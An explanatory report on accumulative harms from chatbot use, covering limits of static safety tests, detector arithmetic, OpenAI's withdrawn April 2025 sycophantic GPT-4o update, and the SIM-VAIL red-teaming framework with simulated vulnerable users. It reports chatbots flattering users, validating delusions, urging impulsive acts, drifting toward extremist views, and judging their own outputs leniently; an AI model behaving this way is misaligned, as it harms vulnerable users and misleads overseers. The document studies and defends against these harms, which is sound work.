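# Anticipating and Monitoring Harms from the Way People Use AI Systems

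## How harm can build up over repeated use of an AI system

An interaction harm arises from a pattern of exchanges between a person and an AI system rather than from any single output. Most of the systems at issue are chatbots that run on large language models, which generate text in reply to the user. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples inappropriate parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments, such as viewers form to television presenters), social manipulation, and overreliance on the system for one's thinking.

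Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate the idea with a college student who uses a chatbot as a companion every day for several months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, and a reviewer who read the whole log might not find a bad one. But over those months the student comes to depend on the chatbot emotionally and lets it shape more and more decisions.

The student is imaginary, and real cases are less clear-cut. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes two reported suicides of people who had used companion chatbots (chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support) intensively for weeks or months beforehand, but notes that these accounts do not establish causation. It also describes an eating-disorder support chatbot that went offline after users reported that it repeatedly advised them to lose weight, restrict calories and weigh themselves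 often. That chatbot followed fixed rules and did not generate its own text, so the problem is older than the current technology.

Many people now report using AI daily, including around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults in surveys that *Tailored to you* (2026) cites. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) sorts the possible effects that grow or first appear with prolonged use into socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical risks. For example, losing a skill through disuse is a cognitive risk, and a slow drift in one's views is an epistemic one.

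Using an AI system over a long period is not in itself harmful. Good advice is supposed to change people, and some studies find that companion chatbots briefly reduce loneliness. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) therefore ask anyone alleging harm to name the adverse outcome and examine how it relates to use of the system.

### Why standard safety tests miss it

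Ibrahim and colleagues want evaluators to adopt what they call interactional ethics, which means treating an AI system as a party to a continuing relationship and asking how that relationship affects the user. Most existing tests are static. They score a single reply to a single prompt, so they can't detect effects that need repetition. One slightly biased answer about a job applicant may do little, but the same bias across many applicants can shape how a manager hires. Warm replies that look harmless one at a time may lead a user to become attached. Some behaviours, such as a model claiming to have human-like desires, sometimes appear only after a few turns, so one-turn tests miss them.

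Many longer tests are red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail in order to find its faults. The testers typically play a user with bad intentions, so their conversations would be quite different from those of the student, who has none. Li and colleagues point out that adding turns also doesn't help much if the scorer still labels only the final answer.

Standard tests also treat users as if they were all the same. Researchers or paid crowdworkers write the prompts, but actual users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models respond to them differently. Ibrahim and colleagues cite findings that a model's refusals of dangerous requests vary with who the user appears to be, and that models show more toxicity towards African American English than towards Standard American English. Averaging results across users then hides any differences that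 remain. Li and colleagues give a parallel from social media, a study of adolescents in which use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. A test that averaged over such a group could show no effect while a minority got steadily worse.

Longer and more varied tests could, in principle, fix both of those faults. A more basic fault would remain, because standard tests measure the model, while an interaction harm is a change in a person. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a lack of construct validity, meaning that the tests don't measure what they are supposed to measure. To test for illegal content, an evaluator only has to classify the text, but finding a manipulative sentence doesn't show whether it changed anyone's decision.

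### From a property of the model to an effect on a person

Ibrahim and colleagues propose writing out the suspected causal chain, from a property of the model to a behaviour that an observer can see to an effect on the user, and then testing its links. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, can serve as an example. The property might be the result of training on human preferences, which can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones. The behaviour would be taking the user's side in every quarrel. The effect, if there is one, would be that the user grows surer of being right or stops asking friends what they think.

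A researcher who writes the chain down knows what to vary (the behaviour) and what to measure (the person). Researchers can measure psychological effects with validated questionnaires, such as the Decision Regret Scale. For effects on conduct, they can count queries and measure the time between them, or check afterwards whether people followed the system's suggestions or disclosed personal information when it asked. Once an experiment with people has linked a behaviour to an effect, evaluators can return to a cheap static test for that behaviour with some reason to trust it. Where nobody has run the experiment, the behaviour is only a risk factor, meaning something observable that could plausibly lead to harm. Researchers measure it because the harm itself doesn't show in the logs.

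The evidence for such a chain can come from controlled studies, chat logs or simulated users. Controlled studies can best establish cause because the researcher decides who gets which version of the system, but they are expensive and artificial, and researchers cannot ethically try to make participants dependent. They also establish cause only for what the researcher randomises. In a four-week trial that Li and colleagues discuss, the assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the design cannot show whether their use was the cause.

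Chat logs record what people actually do, and there are enough of them to include rare events. But developers hold the best logs, privacy concerns limit who may read them, and the public collections come from volunteers who may not be typical. Logs also leave out what happens in users' lives outside the chat. If a user becomes more isolated over six months, the chatbot may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the user to the chatbot, or both, and the transcript could look much the same in each case.

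A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a given profile in conversation with the model under test. It lets researchers study situations too dangerous to try on real people, such as a teenager's growing attachment, and rerun them with one detail changed. However, simulated users are less realistic than real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models tend to portray marginalised groups as more uniform than they are, and Li and colleagues note that distress or dependence in a simulated user does not establish that it occurs in people.

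Prefix replay is a compromise between logs and simulation. The evaluator takes a real conversation, holds it fixed up to one of the user's messages, and has another model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at OpenAI to estimate how an unreleased model will behave in real use. The context is authentic, which is an advantage over earlier tests for the reinforcement of delusions. Those tests did not draw on real users' conversations, according to *DelusionEval* (2026). But *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark that continues real chats in this way, acknowledges that it cannot show how a model's own earlier replies would have changed the course of the conversation. This is a major limitation for studying interaction harms, because the accumulated influence of those replies is what an evaluator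 needs to measure.

All of these methods produce more text than people can read, so evaluators usually use an LLM judge, a language model that scores conversations against a written definition of a behaviour. These judges also make errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that the judge in one production system for handling customer transactions found about a fifth of the kinds of defect present.

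### Before release, during operation, and by withdrawal

A developer can act on such evidence at three points. The first is before release, when it can test and change the model before any member of the public is harmed. But the evidence at that stage is about use that hasn't happened yet.

In runtime monitoring, the developer examines conversations as people have them, automatically or with human reviewers, and adjusts the system in response. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, argues for this because laboratory tests cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions and a model can answer the same input differently on different occasions. It also lists research on feedback loops between people and AI systems as insufficient, which is probably the most important gap for interaction harms. OpenAI's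 *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that warning signs can be spread across separate chats that each look benign alone.

The last option is withdrawal, which can mean ending a conversation, closing a feature, rolling back an update or retiring a model because of harm. Milder restrictions come first. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists limits on who may use a model, how often and for what, along with filters on its outputs, and full shutdown as the most extreme measure. According to the summary, users may also come to depend on a model's capabilities, which makes restricting access harder. It is harder still with interaction harms, because the dependence may itself be the harm, and losing access would then most hurt the users who have the most reason to lose it.

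Reflexive evaluation can connect these points of action, which otherwise do little to support one another. In this approach, evidence from use can change both the tests and the decision to keep the system running. The phrase comes from the study of public policy and development aid, where *How to normalize reflexive evaluation* contrasts the approach with evaluation as performance management. Beers and van Mierlo (2017), in *Reflexivity and Learning in System*, associate reflexivity with challenging undesirable established practices through inquiry, dialogue and learning by doing. Applied to AI, it means treating a harm found during use as evidence of a problem with both the model and the test that missed it. OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which had passed its launch tests, is the kind of event that should prompt such an evaluation.

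Parts of this idea appear in existing work. Williams and colleagues repeat their measurements after release to see how far their predictions were off. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal for an "evaluation feedback loop" between tests before release and monitoring after it. Both mainly improve the tests, and better tests don't oblige anybody to reconsider the decision to deploy. Srivastava (2026) objects in *R-BED* that neither testing nor monitoring determines whether a system should run, be restricted or stop. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and tying it to the exact configuration tested, so that changing the system prompt or a memory setting puts the relevant evidence back in question. Nobody has yet shown that this leads to better decisions, but it does at least prevent an old test result from justifying the use of a product that has since changed.

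### The arithmetic of rare harms

Any such loop depends on finding the harmful cases, which are rare. Prevalence is the share of conversations, messages or users in which a condition occurs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. A detector's recall is the share of real cases it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real.

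Take a hypothetical condition that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a detector with 90% recall that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Run it over 100,000 conversations:

- 100 conversations contain the condition, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 do not, and the detector flags 999 of those.
- Of the 1,089 flagged conversations, 90 are real, which gives a precision of about 8%.

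So roughly eleven of every twelve alarms are false, from a detector that sounds rather good. In general, with prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The formula applies to any detector, whether a keyword filter, an LLM judge or a human reviewer, so it limits every monitoring scheme. Better recall barely helps, because a detector that caught all 100 cases would still have a precision of only 9%. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, faced the same constraint at Pinterest, and they tune their labelling model to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set minimum.

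Detectors that have been tested behave as the formula predicts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) is about a different problem, attackers taking over AI agents, but the same arithmetic applies. One detector in the paper would rank a random attacked run above a random unattacked one about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacked, 7.6% of the runs it flagged had actually been attacked. If 0.1% of runs were attacked, that share would fall to 0.4%.

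Detector errors make it harder to estimate how common a problem is, as well as to catch individual cases. In the hypothetical example, the detector flags 1.09% of conversations, almost eleven times the true rate. A standard correction subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share and divides by recall minus the false positive rate, which recovers the true 0.1%. But the correction requires very precise error rates. A developer who believed the false positive rate was 1.05%, when it was really 1%, would get 0.04% and conclude that the problem was less than half its actual size. Poor recall makes a problem look rarer than it is, and *Catching One in Five* shows that a judge that flags nothing at all cannot put any upper limit on the true rate.

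False positives accumulate when a developer monitors users over time. Suppose the same detector checks each of a healthy user's 30 conversations in a month, and the developer marks a user as at risk after a single flag. If the detector's errors are independent, about 26% of healthy users will be marked as at risk that month. Requiring several flags would lower that share, but the developer would notice real cases later.

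The usual remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first detector flags. If an equally good detector with independent errors re-examined the 1,089 flagged conversations, it would keep 81 real cases and about 10 false ones, for a precision near 89%. But independence is a strong assumption. In the study of hijacked agents, precision at 2% prevalence was 11.7% when the harmless runs were all ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. Similarly, a novelist using a chatbot to draft a deluded character's monologue is likely to set off both detectors for the same reason.

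## The April 2025 GPT-4o update that passed its launch tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The company had several layers of checks, but none of them stopped the update. Much of what outsiders know about the launch review comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published a week later, and most of the rest comes from journalists' interviews with employees.

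The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published before the full account.

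OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed delusional statements. Users had little warning of this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations.

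### How training tipped the model towards flattery

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

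The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and changes to memory and the use of feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the approval signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on approval, the candid reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from the main signal to approval cuts that lead to 0.1. A second such change puts the candid reply 0.2 points behind, so training favours flattery. A developer who tested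 each change alone would see the candid reply win every time, and would notice the shrinking lead only by measuring sycophancy directly.

OpenAI hedged this explanation and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to test it. But the explanation fits what employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews. Teams that examined the update's components concluded that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

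GPT-4o had already been trained on user approval before the April update, through users' choices between pairs of responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted at length in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

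### What each launch check measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, so good results were little evidence of how sycophantic the model was.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user and did not cover unearned praise for an ordinary user's business plan. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. It had begun to measure hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

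Internal experts also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy. This was still the only check that picked up anything, probably because it was the only one in which a person could object to something nobody had thought to measure.

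Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, comparing users who received the new model with users of the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired responses, and usage patterns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the responses of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

The A/B test couldn't serve as an independent check on the training, although it looks like the strongest evidence of the four because it involved real people using the real product. OpenAI had just trained the model to win users' approval, and the test measured that same approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. Later research on Claude conversations found a similar problem, with users giving higher ratings to potentially disempowering exchanges.

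Usage is just as ambiguous. A user may return every day because the chatbot is useful or because they have come to depend on it. Both count as the same number of visits, so the metric can improve as an interaction harm gets worse. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how interactions evolve over time.

### The decision to launch

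OpenAI had good test scores, satisfied users and a few uneasy experts. It launched the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison agreed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), writing that the biggest mistake was letting good results from automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the experts' concerns.

Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was outside the formal test reports, but then the decision-makers had access to a more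 specific warning than "slightly off".

In OpenAI's defence, experts who examine every update presumably dislike something about many of them, and a company that stopped for each complaint would release very little. Without knowing how often such complaints turn out to be right, it's hard to say how seriously OpenAI should have taken this one. But a short delay would have done little harm, and OpenAI could have tested the complaint by giving the old and new models the same bad business plans and comparing the replies.

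### Whether only wide use could have revealed the fault

OpenAI also argued that evaluations won't catch everything, and that real-world use helps to spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. The episode partly supports this. The fault seems to have come from a combination of changes. A small test with real users raised no concerns, but users complained almost as soon as the model was released to everyone.

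However, OpenAI already knew to look for sycophancy. By its own account, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and it had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance that was not yet part of the launch process. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out that week. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

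In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders also received a wave of emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. That same month OpenAI and MIT published a study that linked the heaviest use to the worst mental and social outcomes. One idea from the study was to prompt users to take a break during very long sessions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the full version of Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation, reports that some employees thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea lapsed for months. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

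The larger number of users after the launch probably doesn't explain the complaints either. People in the A/B test presumably saw the same flattery, but OpenAI measured their reactions by ratings and visits. After the launch, users could publicly post absurd replies, such as praise for the potential of a "soggy cereal cafe", and others could recognise the pattern. Asking some of the people in the A/B test what they thought of the model's manner might have revealed the same complaint.

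Public complaints also expose only what users dislike. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in full use for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for many of these cases, and the count cannot establish that any version caused them. Wide use exposed the irritating behaviour within two days, but OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress at the time, so any slower harm from the milder version could continue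 without the company knowing its scale.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour issues, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on imperfect measurements or experts' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to spot checks, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

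OpenAI's record is best on testing. Experts had told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing sycophancy would require changes to how developers train models, and OpenAI made such a change. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users. The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from real traffic and measure sycophancy itself instead of users' approval.

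OpenAI later added launch tests for emotional reliance and for responses to delusions, psychosis and mania. When OpenAI ran the new mental health test on the August 2025 version of its default model, only 27% of responses complied with its policy, compared with 93% for the October version. The test consists of difficult cases, so 27% is not the compliance rate in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI had launched the August model three months after promising reform, without a test that could detect this weakness. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also using simulated users and prefix replay on representative traffic, and had collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release.

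It's harder to tell whether bad results now block a launch. OpenAI released each of the models below even though some offline safety scores had declined. Each score is the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Decline in offline tests | Result of A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slight, on mental health and emotional reliance | Mental health slightly better, emotional reliance worse, both with low confidence |
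| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm from 0.923 to 0.895, sexual content from 0.926 to 0.866 | No observed increase in undesirable responses on self-harm |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm with simulated users from 0.967 to 0.901 | No observed increase on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance |

In these decisions, as in April 2025, the A/B results were reassuring but another test gave a warning. An important difference is that the A/B tests now count undesirable responses. The offline tests are also deliberately hard, so a lower score need not mean more harm in ordinary use. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that for GPT-5.6 Sol, the decline in its self-harm score was statistically significant.

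A small A/B test is weak evidence against such a result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that these measurements have wide error bars because undesirable responses are so rare. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is undesirable and OpenAI examines 50,000 responses from each model. It would expect 5 bad responses from the old model and 7.5 from a new one that is 50% worse. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 3.5, so OpenAI would probably miss the increase. OpenAI said in March 2026, and again in August, that it would investigate the disparities between its offline and online results.

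None of these documents mentions a launch that OpenAI blocked over behaviour, though a cancelled launch might leave no public trace. There is clearer evidence of faster withdrawal. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Such monitoring is better than waiting for users to complain, but the model had already reached the public.

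OpenAI has only partly kept its promise on communication. It now announces small changes of tone, and its system cards disclose declines like those in the table. But its 2026 release notes for updates to the default model describe improvements in style without listing known behavioural limitations, and the August 2026 system card has no section on sycophancy. A statement about the May 2026 update, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, mentions an improvement on sycophancy but gives no figure. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap with their own tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the same model API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed.

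The commercial pressure behind the April decision has continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That December, Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* reported that Altman had asked staff to make "better use of user signals". In June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy and user retention. Investigators may therefore obtain some of the internal records that would show how OpenAI now weighs user signals against its safety tests.

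## Red-teaming chatbots with simulated vulnerable users

A human red-teamer usually starts from a written policy on what a chatbot must not do, then tries to make the chatbot do it. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, a tester can change tactics when the chatbot refuses. But the work is slow and hard to standardise. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, add that testers may converge on stock strategies that don't carry over to real conversations.

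For interaction harms, the larger problem is that testers usually play malicious users. A user with depression who asks whether it's fine to skip therapy again isn't asking for anything forbidden, and a kind reply that agrees breaks no obvious rule. Testers looking for forbidden answers will accept that reply, and adding more of these testers won't change that.

In SIM-VAIL, an adversarial testing framework by Weilnhammer and colleagues, a language model plays a psychologically vulnerable user and tries to draw out harmful replies without asking for anything plainly prohibited.

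### How SIM-VAIL works

Three clinical psychiatrists developed the user profiles, each of which pairs a vulnerability with an intent. The five vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which here means fear of abandonment and a constant need for reassurance. The six intents are what the user wants from the chatbot: confirmation of a belief, permission for or help with a risky action, reassurance that lets the user avoid something, a relationship to depend on, agreement that symptoms are trivial, or admiration for an extreme state of mind.

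Pairing each item on one list with each item on the other gives 30 profiles. The user with depression and avoidance has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy, and keeps asking whether it's okay to take a break from life. The user with psychosis and dependence is suspicious of family and doctors and trusts only the chatbot to tell the truth.

Each test then runs in three steps:

1. An auditor model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives a profile and instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure. It may not directly request step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.
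2. The auditor and the chatbot converse for up to ten turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. The auditor can stop earlier if it judges that a clinically relevant failure has occurred.
3. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, 13 of which concern mental health. They include reinforcing harmful beliefs, encouraging dependence and mishandling self-harm, as well as an overall score for "concerning behavior". Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scores each turn separately.

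Weilnhammer and colleagues ran every profile three times against each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations and 6,329 turns.

### Which users and models had the worst conversations

The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Their replies were most concerning when users glorified an extreme state, sought dependence or planned a risky action, and least concerning when users sought reassurance. The combination of condition and intent also mattered. For example, conversations with OCD users were mostly mild but became more concerning when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or do something risky.

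As a control, the auditor played a psychologically healthy adult with the same six intents. Scores were significantly lower, so the requests alone don't explain the results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, which is almost the minimum. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally scored lower than older ones from the same developer, but Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score in August 2026 suggests the trend may not have continued.

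Scores also rose as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The turn-level judge scored each exchange separately, so the rise wasn't just an effect of judging longer, gloomier transcripts. Individual conversations varied. Some stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, some were bad almost from the start, and some got worse and then recovered.

However, the auditor could press harder with every message, so the rise reflects the user's escalation as well as any drift in the chatbot. Stopping conversations early seems to have affected the scores less. When the researchers continued 766 such conversations to ten turns, the average score rose by only 0.23 points.

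### The proposed loop, and what happens when one reply changes

Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute their results to what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which a supportive reply reinforces the user's particular problem. Suppose a user with OCD asks whether a headache could be a tumour. The chatbot replies that it is certainly nothing, and the anxiety fades. The relief encourages the user to ask again, and each repetition leaves them with less practice at tolerating doubt. Most people could read the same reply without harm. For someone with psychosis, the damaging reply might instead be warm agreement that a coincidence was meaningful.

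If this is right, both the kind and the amount of harm should vary with the user's vulnerability. The researchers checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of scores vary together. The first component, roughly how bad a conversation was overall, accounted for 62% of the variation. The second accounted for 8.5% and separated relational harms, such as dependence and avoidance, from stigma and harm to others. Conversations about psychosis and mania fell towards one end of this second component, and those about depression, OCD and insecure attachment towards the other. The prediction therefore holds, but conversations differed much more in how bad they were overall than in the kind of harm.

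A feedback loop also requires the user to get worse, which tests with simulated users can't show. The claim that such replies would aggravate a real person's condition is an inference from clinical theory.

To test cause and effect within the conversations, the researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 in each of roughly 500 conversations. In one experiment, a model rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, and the chatbot's new answers were much less concerning. In the other, the model rewrote the concerning reply. The chatbot's later replies were then less concerning than in matched conversations that continued from the original reply, and the difference lasted for all five turns the researchers followed.

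That lasting difference was only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so early intervention helped, but one corrected reply would seldom have been enough to make a conversation safe. Rewriting the user's message had a larger immediate effect, about four times as large relative to its variability, so much of a chatbot's score seems to depend on what the user has just written. A developer can rewrite only the chatbot's side of the conversation, and Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest using a classifier that checks each reply and triggers a safer version before the user sees it. The classifier would have to be reliable on single replies.

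### How well the judge agrees with doctors

The evidence on single replies comes from 27 doctors in the UK and US, who rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the reply or how the judge had scored it. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at 0.41.

The judge predicts a doctor's opinion at least as well as another doctor does, but doctors often disagree with each other. A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the doctors' ratings unexplained. If the doctors' disagreements are random, averaging many doctors' ratings would cancel them out, and the judge's correlation with that average would be about 0.49/√0.41, or 0.77. The judge is therefore much more useful for comparing large groups of conversations, such as those about psychosis and those about OCD, than for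 deciding whether to rewrite a particular reply.

The disagreements may not be random, though. Only ten of the doctors named a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. The doctors also saw one exchange at a time, so their ratings can't confirm the judge's assessment of how harm builds up over a conversation. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored a third of the full conversations and agreed well with the judge (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But Weilnhammer had helped write the profiles and select the 13 dimensions, so shared assumptions may partly explain their agreement.

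A second judge from another developer, GPT-5.2, gave similar scores to the first (correlation 0.91). Two language models could make the same mistakes, so comparison with human graders is more informative. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which also used a simulated user, reports that none of its main results changed when an LLM judge replaced the human graders.

However, models score their own conversations leniently. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had four chatbots judge conversations that included their own, the chatbots scored themselves on average 0.9 points lower than the other judges scored them. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was not one of the nine chatbots tested. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which supplied the turn-by-turn scores, was also tested, so its own turn-by-turn results are less reliable.

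For political violence, experts also have to decide what counts as harm. Elevate, a 2026 benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, tests how chatbots respond to people who may be drifting towards violent extremism. The foundation supports the commitments that governments and technology companies made after the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand. Its adviser Mackenzie Rice told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that most previous work had focused on operational misuse, such as help with planning attacks or producing propaganda. Elevate covers an earlier stage, when someone's motivation to cause harm is still developing.

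The benchmark has two types of scenario and has tested 11 chatbots. In the first type, the user seeks information, and the chatbot should notice signs of risk and decline to answer fully. In the second, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid pushing them towards an extremist ideology. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the scenarios draw on open-source intelligence research and that a panel reviews them for accuracy. Some of the panel's members work with people leaving violent extremism, so they have met the kind of person the model imitates.

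A chatbot fails a scenario if a majority of the judges vote to fail it. Rice says the foundation did not require unanimity because people disagree about how much risk is too much, especially when a user may only be venting. A majority vote gives a verdict even when the judges disagree, but it counts a narrow failure the same as a unanimous one. Developers would need the vote counts to tell the two apart.

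Judges are likely to disagree about some cases. In a test conversation reported in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), the companion chatbot Nomi gradually gave ground to a user who complained about feminism. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that after ten exchanges Nomi concluded, "I will no longer defend feminism." One judge might call this radicalisation, while another might think the chatbot had only conceded an argument.

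### An auditor that is trying to find failures

SIM-VAIL's auditor had instructions to elicit a failure, so a chatbot's score depends partly on how good the auditor is at eliciting one. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked this by retesting Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both auditor and judge. Claude's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9.

The researchers note that 1.9 is still lower than the 3.02 of the next-best model, GPT-5, and conclude that Claude's good result was not due to using an auditor and judge from the same family. But the 3.02 came from the original auditor and judge. The new pair might have given every other chatbot a higher score too, or found weaknesses only in Claude. Because the researchers changed the auditor and judge together, it's also impossible to tell which caused the increase. The ranking may well be right, but the scores depend on which models are used as auditor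 and judge.

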